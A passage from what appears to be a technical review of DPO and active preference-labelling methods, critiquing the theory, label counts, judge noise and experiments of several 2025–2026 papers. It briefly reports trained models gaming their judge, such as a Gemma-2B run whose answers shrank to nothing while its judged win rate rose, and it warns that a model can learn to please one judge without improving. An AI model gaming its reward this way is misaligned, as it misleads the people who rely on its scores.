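| A, two short lines | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| B, adds boxes one at a time | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| C, sound method with a slip | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| D, wrong method | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Unlike an answer checker, the utilities credit C for its method and score A slightly above B. Only D scores below 0.4 and goes to repair.

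The appendices contradict parts of this description. In the main text, repair stops at a utility of 0.6, but in the detailed protocol it stops at 0.4. More importantly, at least 74% of second-phase pairs compare solutions with different strategies, because both solutions are originals in 1,989 of the 2,680 pairs and each problem has only one original per strategy. The listed combinations, such as numerical against step-by-step, confirm this. The experiment therefore cannot show what a phase devoted purely to execution would achieve.

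One solution per strategy is also too few to tell a good strategy from a lucky attempt. If the algebraic solution contains an arithmetic slip, the method records a win for another strategy, even if algebra suits the problem best. Several solutions per strategy would give a fairer comparison, but the judge would have to score them all.

Mohsin and colleagues separate the phases because a pair such as second-best against worst raises the probability of a strategy that is not the best, which they regard as a conflicting signal. However, the 28 pairs do not contradict each other, since they all agree with one ranking. At the start of DPO, training on all of them pushes the best solution up by seven units and the second-best up by five, and pushes the worst down by seven. Training on only the best-against-all pairs also pushes the best up by seven, but pushes every other solution down by one.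 This uses 21 fewer pairs per problem, but treats a solution that is nearly as good as the best the same as a useless one.

### What DPO does with a utility

The first theoretical result in the paper is that DPO recovers the utilities. At the lowest possible loss, the gap in implicit reward between two solutions should equal the gap in utility, so that

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = U(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every solution to a problem. The trained model would then be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{U/\beta}$, the optimum from the DPO derivation with $U$ as the score.

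The proof assumes that the judge's verdicts are random and follow Bradley-Terry, so a solution whose utility is higher by $\Delta U$ wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta U)$. In the training data, however, the solution with the higher utility always wins. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, which does not contain the utilities. As derived in the appendix, its slope with respect to the reward gap is $\sigma(\Delta \hat r) - 1$. This is negative for every finite gap, so each pair keeps pushing the rewards of its two solutions apart until training stops.

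There are two ways to make the result hold. The developer can draw each winner at random with probability $\sigma(\Delta U)$, or use that probability directly as a soft target:

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta\hat r) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta\hat r), \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta U).$$

The push towards the better solution is now $\beta\big(p - \sigma(\Delta\hat r)\big)$, which is zero when the reward gap equals the utility gap and reverses when the reward gap is larger. The table compares the two kinds of label for $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the paper's second phase. The last column gives the factor by which training on soft targets would eventually change the ratio of the two solutions' probabilities.

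| Pair | Utility gap | First push, fixed winner | First push, soft target | Final change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 2.7 times |
| A against C | 0.46 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 99 times |
| A against D | 0.78 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 2,400 times |

With fixed winners, a slight difference in style gets the same initial weight in training as the difference between a right and a wrong method. The scores affect which pairs enter training and which side wins, but the size of the gap between them has no further effect. Soft targets preserve that information. They also avoid the noise of picking winners at random, which would be severe here. At a gap of 0.3, the better solution would win only 57% of the time, and it would take about 180 random verdicts to distinguish that from a coin toss at two standard errors.

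Mohsin and colleagues report a strong linear relation between implicit rewards and utilities ($R^2 = 0.97$) as evidence for the result. A linear relation is weaker than the claimed equality, because $R^2$ would be the same if the rewards grew ten times as fast as the utilities.

Because the utilities lie between 0 and 1, the formula also gives a perfect solution a probability of at most $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ of beating the worst possible one. Real judges prefer a right answer to a wrong one more consistently than this. A scale factor $\kappa$ corrects the problem by making the probability $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta U)$. With $\kappa = 5$, A beats D 98% of the time and B 62% of the time. The developer can fit $\kappa$ to a random check set of real comparisons, as with a temperature. Since the final model depends on $\kappa/\beta$, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 5 without also raising $\beta$ would move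 the model much further from the reference.

Cal-DPO, the DPO variant mentioned earlier, limits the reward gap by adding squared penalties that pull the winner's implicit reward towards a fixed positive value and the loser's towards a fixed negative one. Graded utilities could replace those two values, but the developer would have to choose the constant $c(x)$ for each problem.

### The claimed saving of K log K

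The second theoretical result concerns the number of labels. For $N$ problems with $K$ solutions each, Mohsin and colleagues compare

$$\text{comparisons: } N K^2 \log K + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{utility scores: } N K + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring constant factors. Here $d$ measures how flexible the reward model is, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in utility. If the first term dominates, scores need fewer labels by a factor of $K \log K$, which the paper puts at about 24 for eight solutions.

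The $K^2 \log K$ term comes from drawing pairs at random, with repeats, until every pair has come up. Eight solutions form 28 pairs, and covering them all takes 110 draws on average. A developer who can choose the pairs needs far fewer comparisons if the judge never makes a mistake.

| Goal and method | Judgements per problem |
|---|---|
| Best solution, by a knockout | 7 comparisons |
| Full ranking, from utility scores | 8 scores |
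| Full ranking, by merge sort | at most 17 comparisons |
| Every pair, once each | 28 comparisons |
| Full ranking, from random pairs with repeats | about 73 comparisons on average |
| Every pair, from random pairs with repeats | about 110 comparisons on average |

Ranking the eight solutions takes 73 random draws because all seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking must be drawn, and only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours. The $K^2 \log K$ growth is therefore correct for random draws. But the first training phase needs only the best solution, which a knockout tournament finds in seven comparisons, one fewer than the eight scores. The other solutions then count as losers because the preferences are consistent.

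According to the appendix, an adaptive method needs only about $K \log K$ comparisons. The defence given for random sampling is that it is the usual practice when judges label in batches, and that adaptive sorting needs immediate, reliable answers. This is a fair objection to sorting one comparison at a time, but it does not explain why a developer would pay twice for the same error-free comparison, since labelling each pair once needs no adaptation.

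The two results also make different assumptions about noise. The label count assumes that every comparison is correct and every utility is exact, whereas the first result holds only if verdicts are noisy. If verdicts followed $\sigma(\Delta U)$, a utility gap of 0.1 would take about 1,600 comparisons to settle, as with the close pair A and B earlier. Noisy scores would need repetition too, so which kind of label requires fewer labels in total depends on how noisy each kind is.

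The shared term $d/\varepsilon^2$ can also outweigh the saving. A linear output layer with 2,048 features has a $d$ of about 2,048, and one calculation in the appendix uses an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, which makes the shared term about 819,000. The term for comparisons is about 86,000 and the one for scores is about 3,600, so adding the shared term to both would reduce the saving from a factor of 24 to about 1.1. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors.

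Part of the saving comes from counting a score and a comparison as equal, even though a comparison gives at most one bit of information and a score with ten distinguishable levels can give 3.3 bits. For a model judge, scoring may well be more efficient, because scoring eight solutions means reading eight texts, while comparing all 28 pairs means reading 56. A human judge who gives scores has to apply the same scale to every solution, which comparisons don't require.

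Mohsin and colleagues trained on 5,830 pairs, compared with the 12,600 pairs that 450 problems with eight solutions each can form. The judge made about 6,470 judgements, scoring 3,600 original solutions and about 2,870 texts added by the repairs. Each repaired text needed a score to decide whether to continue.

A more direct test of efficiency varied the amount of second-phase data and measured how well the trained models predicted held-out comparisons. With all the data, CU-DPO beat ordinary DPO, which uses right-or-wrong labels, by 2.2 to 2.5 points on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. With three quarters of the data, it came within 0.3 points of ordinary DPO trained on the full set. With only a quarter of the data, about 670 pairs, ordinary DPO was ahead by 0.8 to 1.2 points. A developer with a small label budget would be working in this range. The researchers suggest that the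 finer distinctions in graded scores become useful only when there is enough data.

### Judge noise and small margins

Mohsin and colleagues deliberately include second-phase pairs whose utilities differ by less than 0.15, arguing that these pairs teach the model subtle differences between good solutions. The share of such pairs is 25% in the main text but 43% in the detailed count.

The judge's noise makes many of these labels doubtful. When Qwen scored 200 solutions five times each, scores for the same solution had a standard deviation of 0.087, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.123. If all true gaps are equally likely beforehand, a measured gap gives the right order with the following probability.

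| Measured gap in utility | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 79% |
| 0.15 | 89% |
| 0.30 | 99% |

The first phase has the same problem. The main text gives an average gap of 0.35 between the best solution and the others, which cannot be right because the average gap between the best and worst solutions is only 0.295. The appendix gives an average of 0.214 and a median of 0.136. The paper's robustness proof guarantees the right order only for gaps above 0.34, so it doesn't cover most first-phase pairs.

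Scoring each solution four times and averaging would halve the noise, raising the chance of ordering a pair correctly from 66% to 79% at a gap of 0.05. Repetition would not remove errors the judge makes every time, such as a preference for a particular style. Agreement between judges is a better check on those. Four other models ranked solutions similarly to Qwen, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about one pair in ten differently. However, all five are language models and may share some biases.

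The evidence for training on small-margin pairs is weak. Mohsin and colleagues do not compare the second phase with and without them, so any gain from that phase could come from the repaired solutions or the extra training. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments are evidence against them, since pairs of two highly rated answers improved the language model much less than pairs with a wide gap in quality. Small-margin pairs make the most sense late in training, once the model orders the obvious pairs correctly, and only with repeated scores or soft targets.

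The same reasoning applies to whole prompts. A prompt's preference variance is the variance of the win probability $p$ across pairs of the model's answers. Every pair counts in both orders, so $p$ averages 50%. DPO's first push on a pair averages $\beta(p - 0.5)$, so the mean squared push for a prompt is exactly $\beta^2$ times its preference variance. The four solutions in the opening example, with win probabilities from 62 to 95%, have a preference variance of 0.12. Three correct solutions with win probabilities of 52, 57 and 59% have a preference variance of 0.0045, about 26 times smaller, so the model has little to learn from DPO on that prompt.

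However, preference variance is a poor guide to where the judge is needed. In mathematics, it is highest when the candidates include both right and wrong solutions, and an answer checker is enough to tell those apart. It also differs from epistemic uncertainty, because a preference model trained on nothing like the candidates may predict 50% for every pair, which gives a variance of zero even though labels would be very informative.

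### Margins and a learned noise scale

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* lets the training loss take account of both the strength of a preference and the noise in it. Here the annotators chose a winner and rated how strongly they preferred it. The rating sets a margin $m$, and a small network predicts a noise scale $q(x)$ for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2. The method, called UNM-DPO, replaces the reward gap $\Delta\hat r$ in the DPO loss with one of two expressions:

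$$\text{AO: } \frac{\Delta \hat r}{q(x)} - m, \qquad\qquad \text{WR: } \frac{\Delta \hat r - m}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose the reward gap is 1.5, the margin is 1 and the scale is 2. AO gives −0.25 because a prompt this noisy needs a reward gap above 2 for a positive result. WR gives 0.25 because the required gap is 1 regardless of noise. In WR, the scale only softens the penalty for falling short. In both versions, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past the margin, so the reward gap has no finite target.

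To learn the scale, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and train five extra pilot models, each on four of the groups. They then use each pilot to compute reward gaps for the group left out of its training, and fit the network to the differences between those gaps and the margins. The network learns a larger scale for kinds of prompts where the pilots' reward gaps fall short of the margins. The scale is one number per prompt, not a posterior, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* acknowledges that it can reflect difficult tasks or pilot errors as well as noisy labels.

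The paper also proves that the margins can determine the scale for a single prompt only if no assignment of one number to each answer reproduces every margin as a difference. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by a margin of 1, no such assignment exists, and the margins determine $q$. If A beats C by 2 instead, an assignment exists, and $q$ could be anything. Graded utilities assign one number to each answer, so replacing the annotators' margins with gaps in utility would never identify the scale for a single prompt. Repeated scoring would be a better way to estimate the noise.

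The experiments used general prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset. A reward model compared the answers with those of an ordinary DPO model. The table gives win rates on 800 prompts, counting ties as half a win. Fixing the scale at 1 keeps the margins but removes the learned noise.

| Model | Margin only | Margin and learned scale (WR) | WR with rewards averaged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1 billion) | 50.6% | 55.9% | 61.5% |
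| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion) | 54.8% | 55.8% | 65.3% |

The learned scale raised the win rate by about 5 points on the smaller model but only 1 on the larger. It mattered more on the larger model when rewards were averaged per token, with a win rate of 65.3% compared with 56.6% for a fixed scale. These results are promising for a model with 1 billion parameters, but they come from a single training seed, and each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The five pilots also require considerable extra training.

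### An anchor for each prompt

Another approach compares each answer with a learned reference level instead of with a rival. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, call this level an anchor. Their method, UAPO, predicts an anchor $a(x)$ from the prompt and trains on the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - a(x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(a(x) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

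The first term pushes the winner above the anchor, and the second pushes the loser below it. Since each term involves only one answer, the developer can train on a good answer without a matching bad one. The developer could get such data from graded scores by counting answers above some utility as good.

Wang and colleagues interpret the anchor as an uncertainty penalty $\hat u(x)$ and describe the trained model as proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r(x,y) - \hat u(x))/\beta}$. But the penalty is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, just as $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO. To make the model cautious about unfamiliar answers, the penalty would have to depend on the answer as well as the prompt. The anchor may still make training more stable.

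On AlpacaEval 2, the anchor raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 20.5 to 23.1% on Mistral-7B and from 68.8 to 70.2% on Gemma-2-9B, and did not change it on Llama-3-8B (41.2%). But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts, it lowered the scores of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by about 2 points.

To test robustness to noisy labels, Wang and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in 40% of the training pairs. They then compared SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, with and without an anchor. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.1% of its original value with the anchor and by 9.0% without it. On Llama-3-8B, it fell by 4.9% with the anchor and 6.4% without it, but the raw win rate fell by 12.2% with the anchor and 2.9% without it. The anchor therefore does not reliably protect against noisy labels.

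### Choosing pairs by their gain in utility

With a utility for each candidate, a developer can ask which pair would raise the model's expected utility most in one DPO step. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive an answer by comparing the direction of the DPO update with the direction that increases expected utility fastest. They assume that the log-probability gradients of different answers have the same length and are nearly at right angles. The gain from a pair is then roughly proportional to

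$$\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta\hat r)\big)\,\big(w_w U_w - w_l U_l\big),$$

where $w = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ corrects for the fact that the reference model wrote the answers. Before training, both weights are 1 and the reward gap is zero, so the best pair is simply the one with the widest gap in utility.

As training proceeds, the first factor gives more weight to pairs the model has not yet learned. Suppose the model already gives A a 93% chance against D but only 50% against C. With the utilities from the table and weights of 1, A against D scores 0.07 × 0.78 = 0.05 and A against C scores 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23, so A against C is now the better choice. The formula de-emphasises confident preferences, although Jin and colleagues describe the factor as emphasising them.

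The weights make the result depend on where the utility scale starts. With utilities of 0.9 for the winner and 0.6 for the loser, and weights of 0.5 and 1 respectively, the second factor is −0.15, which suggests that the pair would do harm. Subtracting 0.5 from both utilities only moves the starting point of the scale, but it changes the factor to +0.1. Jin and colleagues also give a version without the weights, which avoids this problem.

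The assumption that the gradients are at right angles is doubtful for mathematical solutions, which often share most of their text. If the gradients have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the gain keeps its sign but shrinks to a tenth of its value at right angles. A repaired solution that differs from the original in one line may therefore teach the model less than the gap in utility suggests. The method was designed for personal writing style, with an automatic score standing in for the user's taste, and its experiments do not test mathematics.

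### Putting a posterior over the utilities

None of these methods puts a posterior over the utilities, but one could be added to the formulas in two places. The following constructions are untested.

The developer can first use the posterior to set the soft target, by averaging the win probability over the posterior samples instead of using a single estimate of the gap, and then train DPO towards that average. In the earlier example, where the gap has mean 2 and variance 4, the target is about 78%, and training stops at an implicit reward gap of about 1.3 instead of 2. The language model therefore changes less on pairs where the preference model is uncertain, and the target changes as new labels arrive. On unlabelled pairs, this is safer than pseudo-labels, because the gradient falls to zero once the language model's implicit reward gap matches the target.

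Any preference model that predicts pair probabilities can supply these targets, including a Bayesian version of the general preference model. If the probabilities form a cycle, however, DPO can only fit them approximately.

A posterior can also show which labels would help DPO most. Without a judge, the developer would train on the winner with the higher average score, and the expected gain is proportional to the size of the average gap $\Delta$. A judge who always picks the better solution raises this to the average size of the gap. The value of asking is therefore

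$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta| - |\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta\,|.$$

For the posterior from the earlier comparison of acquisition rules, where E's score is either 2.5 or −0.5, the values are as follows.

| Pair | Size of average gap | Average size of gap | Value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against E | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| A against E | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| E against C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| E against D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
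| A against D | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first three pairs rank in the same order as under BALD. The rules differ on E against D. BALD gives this pair an expected information gain of 0.16 bits because the size of the gap is uncertain, but the label has no value for DPO with fixed winners because E wins in every posterior sample.

This rule counts only a label's immediate effect on the language model and leaves out what the preference model would learn from it about other pairs. It also assumes a noiseless judge, so it would miss useful questions if the posterior wrongly ruled out one of the outcomes. A developer could use BALD in the early rounds, while the preference model is still learning, and switch to this rule once a random check set shows that the model's predictions are well calibrated.

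## Measuring whether selection saves labels

An active method saves labels if it needs fewer than random choice to reach the same quality. Random choice takes no computation and spreads the labels over the whole pool, so a selection rule has to save enough labels to justify its extra computation and any loss of coverage.

### A fair comparison

A fair test changes only the rule that picks the pairs. Both methods start from the same model, draw on the same prompts, sample the same number of answers per prompt and get the same number of labels. The two language models diverge after the first round, so their later answers will differ, but the sampling settings should stay the same. The number of training steps should also match, because otherwise a method that adds extra pairs may improve only because its model trained for longer.

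Unequal tuning can make a selection rule look better than it is. Suppose eight versions of a rule are all exactly as good as random choice, and results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the eight will score about 2.1 points above random choice on average. Retraining the chosen version with new random seeds removes this advantage.

A developer also needs several seeds for the final comparison. At the same standard deviation, a developer with three runs per method can detect only differences above about 2.4 points at two standard errors. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 18 runs per method. The final grade should come from a judge or test that did not supply the training labels, because a model can learn to score higher with one judge without improving in other ways.

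Calculating how many labels selection saves requires a curve of quality against number of labels, since results at one budget are not enough. *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (2024) gives an example of such a curve for random selection, with results averaged over repeated DPO training runs on random subsets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the data. Measuring the saving from an active method requires a second curve for that method over the same budgets.

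### From two curves to a net saving

The table gives invented accuracies for a small model on a mathematics test.

| Training labels | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| 1,000 | 54.0% | 55.5% |
| 2,000 | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| 4,000 | 58.0% | 59.5% |

Random choice needs 4,000 labels to reach 58% and active selection needs 2,000, so the gross saving is 2,000 labels. The net saving is

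$$N_{\text{random}} - N_{\text{active}} - N_{\text{check}} - \frac{\text{extra answers} \times \text{cost per answer}}{\text{cost per label}}.$$

Suppose the active loop ran for four rounds and used 200 random pairs in each to check calibration. Suppose it also sampled 16 answers for each of the 2,000 pairs it chose, for a total of 32,000 answers, plus 1,600 for the checks. Random selection needed 8,000 answers for its 4,000 pairs. If generating and scoring an answer costs 0.1 cents, the active loop's extra 25,600 answers cost $25.60.

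| Labels | Human judge, 30 cents | Model judge, 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gross saving | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Calibration checks | −800 | −800 |
| Extra answers, converted to labels | −85 | −2,560 |
| Net saving | 1,115 | −1,360 |

Adding old check pairs to the training data would recover part of the 800. The result also depends on the target. At 54%, active selection needs about 660 labels and random choice needs 1,000, so the checks alone use more labels than active selection saves.

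Any such reading is imprecise when the curves are flat. Here, random choice gains 2 points each time the labels double. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the gap between the methods is 1.2 points, or 0.6 of a doubling. Random choice might therefore need anywhere from 2,600 to 6,100 labels to match the active model trained on 2,000. At the lower end, active selection would lose money even with human judges.

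### Random choice in 27 settings

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, from April 2026, meets most of the conditions for a fair test. It compares random pairs with a rule based on the method of Muldrew and colleagues, which favours high-entropy prompts and pairs with large gaps in implicit reward. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B were each trained with DPO on their own answers for 625 steps of 64 pairs. The settings list four updates per sample, which implies about 10,000 labels per run.

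The judges included a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), a safety model (Beaver-7B), a strong reward model (Skywork, 8 billion parameters) and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers ran three seeds per setting and measured how often the trained model beat its fine-tuned starting point, according to the judge used in that setting. Each row of the results table covers the three smaller models, except the last, which covers Qwen2.5-7B with three GPT-5 judges.

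| Task | Judge | Settings where active selection led | Average difference from random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver-7B | 3 of 3 | +7.5 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | 2 of 3 | +13.4 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | 1 of 3 | −1.6 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 0 of 3 | −9.7 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | 0 of 3 | −5.7 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | 1 of 3 | −6.7 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | 0 of 3 | −21.1 |
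| UltraFeedback | Skywork | 3 of 3 | +9.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 family | 0 of 3 | −5.5 |

Active selection beat random choice in 10 of the 27 settings, but its win rate was 2.2 points lower on average. Many of the largest differences come from settings in which some runs collapsed. When Gemma-2B trained with Beaver as its judge, for example, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to nothing by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. The researchers caught such cases by also testing the models on seven standard benchmarks. With Gemma-2B and Beaver, active selection left benchmark accuracy almost unchanged, while random choice lowered it by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which would fit one collapsed run out of three.

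Average losses of about 9 points or more occurred in six settings with random selection and in three with active selection. The paper suggests that active selection may therefore help to stabilise fragile models. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because chance could easily produce that difference.

None of the six settings with GPT-5 judges showed a collapse, and random selection beat active selection in all six, by 3.4 to 18.7 points. The paper's summary, that active selection brings negligible improvement, therefore understates how poorly the rule did here. One likely reason is that the rule favors confident pairs, which barely change the model when its predictions are right. Qwen2.5-7B barely improved with active selection, winning 49 to 52% of comparisons with its starting point, compared with 53 to 58% with random selection.

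Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The paper treats this twentyfold overhead as a strong argument against the method. But if a cycle covers 64 pairs, its human labels cost at least $19, while the extra computing time costs about 14 cents at an assumed $3 per GPU hour. With human judges, the overhead would hardly matter if active selection saved labels.

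### Does a good pool explain the result?

The researchers suggest that modern language models learn so much before alignment that preference training mainly adjusts their style. Nearly any pair of the model's own answers would then be useful for training, and random selection would already provide variety. All four models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the result applies directly to small models. The explanation is less certain than the result because no experiment varied the quality of the pool. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a model's own answers are not always the best data for DPO.

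Results on math problems give some reason to think that how much selection helps depends more on a model's skill at the task than on its size. *CoAct* compares random choice with three active rules at 300 labels per round for four rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen3-4B started at 88% and the four methods finished within 1.0 point of each other. Llama3-8B started at 24%, and the best rule finished 4.8 points above random choice. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama3-8B started below 5% and the best rule finished 1.0 point above random choice. Selection may help most at intermediate skill, since a very weak model's pool may contain too few good solutions for any rule to find.

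The two papers also tested opposite selection rules, though both cite Muldrew and colleagues. *CoAct* selects the pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* selects those with the largest. Its negative result is therefore evidence mainly against selecting pairs the model is confident about. The result is also of little use for judging small budgets, because two methods can perform equally well at 10,000 labels even if one improved faster over the first 1,000.

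### What the positive results compare

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) separates methods that improve the preference model, such as BAL-PM, from those that select data for DPO, such as ActiveDPO. Training the preference model with fewer labels does not necessarily reduce the number needed to align the language model. The published gains were also measured against quite different baselines and with quite different budgets.

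| Method | Baseline | Labels | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAL-PM | Random pairs from a pool with many repeated prompts | 33 or 68% fewer | Preference model |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by older rules | 5,000 to 10,000 | Language model, using answers from 30 models |
| ActiveDPO, from Lin and colleagues | Random pairs and two other rules | 50 per round | Language model, graded by the reward model that labelled the pairs |
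| Greedy rule of Zhao and Jun | Random pairs and four other rules | Several budgets | Reward model |

These results don't contradict *Random Is Hard to Beat*, because the pools and baselines differ. ActiveDPO comes closest to contradicting it, since it also selects from a small model's own answers, but it used far fewer labels per round. A developer who samples from one small model should therefore expect a smaller saving than the headline figures, and should test for it at the planned labeling budget.

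### Why uncertain pairs expose the judge's errors

The judge is another source of error in these comparisons, and selection can make its errors more frequent. A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% favours close pairs such as A and B. In the opening table of win probabilities, the judge disagrees with the majority preference in 38% of comparisons between A and B, compared with 18% for pairs chosen at random from the six.

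Bias does the most damage on pairs with small score gaps, which are the pairs uncertainty-based selection tends to select. Suppose a model judge adds 1 to the score of the longer solution. B is longer than A, so A's lead of 0.5 becomes a deficit of 0.5, and the judge now prefers B 62% of the time. The same bonus for D would reduce A's chance of beating it only from 95% to 88%. A bias can reverse the usual verdict only when it is larger than the true gap.

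A judge that is calibrated on the full pool of pairs can still be miscalibrated on the pairs an acquisition rule selects. Suppose a judge always gives the longer solution a 60% chance of winning, while people prefer it 50% of the time on hard problems and 70% of the time on easy ones. If the pool has equal numbers of hard and easy problems, the judge is perfectly calibrated on it. If the rule then takes 80% of its pairs from hard problems, people prefer the longer solution in 54% of the selected pairs, so the judge overestimates its chance of winning by 6 percentage points.

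### Choosing pairs for a biased judge

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, build the bias into the selection rule. Let $x$ be the feature difference between two answers and $w$ a set of features that describe the judge's bias, such as a difference in length. The model is

$$p_{\text{human}} = \sigma(x^\top\theta), \qquad p_{\text{judge}} = \sigma(x^\top\theta + w^\top a).$$

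The weights $\theta$ describe human preferences and $a$ describes the bias. Both are unknown, so the method estimates them together from many judge labels and a few human ones. The useful information about $\theta$ is then

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top,$$

where $A$ is the information about human preferences if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures the overlap between them. For example, one set of pairs might have $A = 1$, $D = 1$ and $C = 0.9$ because the better solutions are usually the longer ones. Its useful information is only 0.19. A second set with $A = 0.5$ and no overlap provides 0.5, although a rule that ignored bias would choose the first. If quality and length always rose together, judge labels alone could never separate them.

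Nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD) chooses the pairs that minimise $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(G\, I_{\text{eff}}^{-1})$. The matrix $G$ gives more weight to errors that would change the final model's answers.

Du and colleagues tested NAOD on human comparisons of chatbots from the public site Chatbot Arena. They used 17 model judges, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels per test. Regret in the table measures how far the answer probabilities implied by the learned scores are from those implied by a human reference.

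| Selection | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Same design, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Entropy-based selection did worse than collecting no labels, as expected if it concentrates on the judge's errors. NAOD's regret was 29% lower than that of the corresponding design that ignores bias, and 59% lower than that of random selection. But its accuracy in predicting human choices was only 0.05 points higher than with random selection, so the practical gain may be small. The experiment scored fixed answers and did not train a language model.

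The label budgets also exclude 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge verdicts, which the researchers used to learn the bias features. That is almost 17 times the largest human budget in the test. In their theory, the total error is $\Phi/n + C_P/m$, where $n$ is the number of new judge labels, $m$ is the number of earlier comparisons, and the two constants depend on the design. In one simulation, the second term was as large as the first when $m$ was a quarter of $n$. In another, NAOD did worse than the design that ignores bias when $m$ was small, matched it around $m = n$, and was better by $m = 2n$. A developer without a large set of existing human labels may therefore do better with a simpler design.

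### Dividing labels between an expert and the model

*CoAct*, also from April 2026, saves expert labels by having the language model label some pairs itself. The model solves each problem eight times. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the winner, and one with the rarest becomes the loser. The pair counts as reliable if at least four of the eight solutions (five in physics) give the winning answer.

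The expert checks 300 pairs per round. Half are the pairs with the lowest agreement. The other half come from the reliable group and cover problems whose internal features are far from those of problems the expert has already confirmed. This is meant to catch errors the model makes consistently. In the last round on GSM8K, about 83% of the pairs chosen this way had the wrong winner. The remaining reliable pairs go straight into training, along with self-labelled pairs on new problems the model writes.

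With Llama3-8B, *CoAct* reached 43.6% on GSM8K, compared with 34.6% for random selection. However, the random baseline trained only on its 1,200 expert labels, while *CoAct* trained on 3,912 pairs. An ablation separates the sources of the gain.

| Training data for Llama3-8B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, expert labels only | 34.57% | 12.07% |
| *CoAct* selection, expert labels only | 36.38% | 11.95% |
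| With self-labelled pairs | 41.23% | 12.12% |
| With new problems as well | 43.58% | 14.46% |

Selection accounts for 1.8 points of the 9-point gain on GSM8K and none of the gain on MATH. Most of the improvement came from extra data that needed no expert. That improvement is still useful, but a fair test of selection would compare it with random choice using the same extra data and training steps.

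The paper describes its labels as human, but in the experiments GPT-5 produced them while seeing the correct answers. An ordinary answer checker could have done most of this labelling. The supporting theory assumes that the model's labelling errors are random. Under that assumption, a label with error rate $\epsilon$ is worth at most $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ of a correct one, so 565 self-labels with 20% errors are worth at most 203 expert labels. If the model repeats the same mistake on similar problems, its errors are systematic, and using those labels could be worse than leaving them out.

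### DOTA saves compute

The pair-selection rules discussed so far generate many answers and then discard most of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, published in the proceedings of the database conference VLDB in 2026, choose the questions before generating answers. Their method, DOTA, first generates answers to a random 3% of the questions and uses them to train a model that groups similar questions. It then samples a few questions from a group, generates a pair of answers to each, has a reward model label them, and scores the group by the average of

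$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

A high score means the model assigns a higher probability to the losing answers than to the winning ones. DOTA samples high-scoring groups more often, with a bonus for groups it has rarely sampled, and stops at 30% of the questions in each of three rounds. The table gives the results for two small models on dialogue data. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

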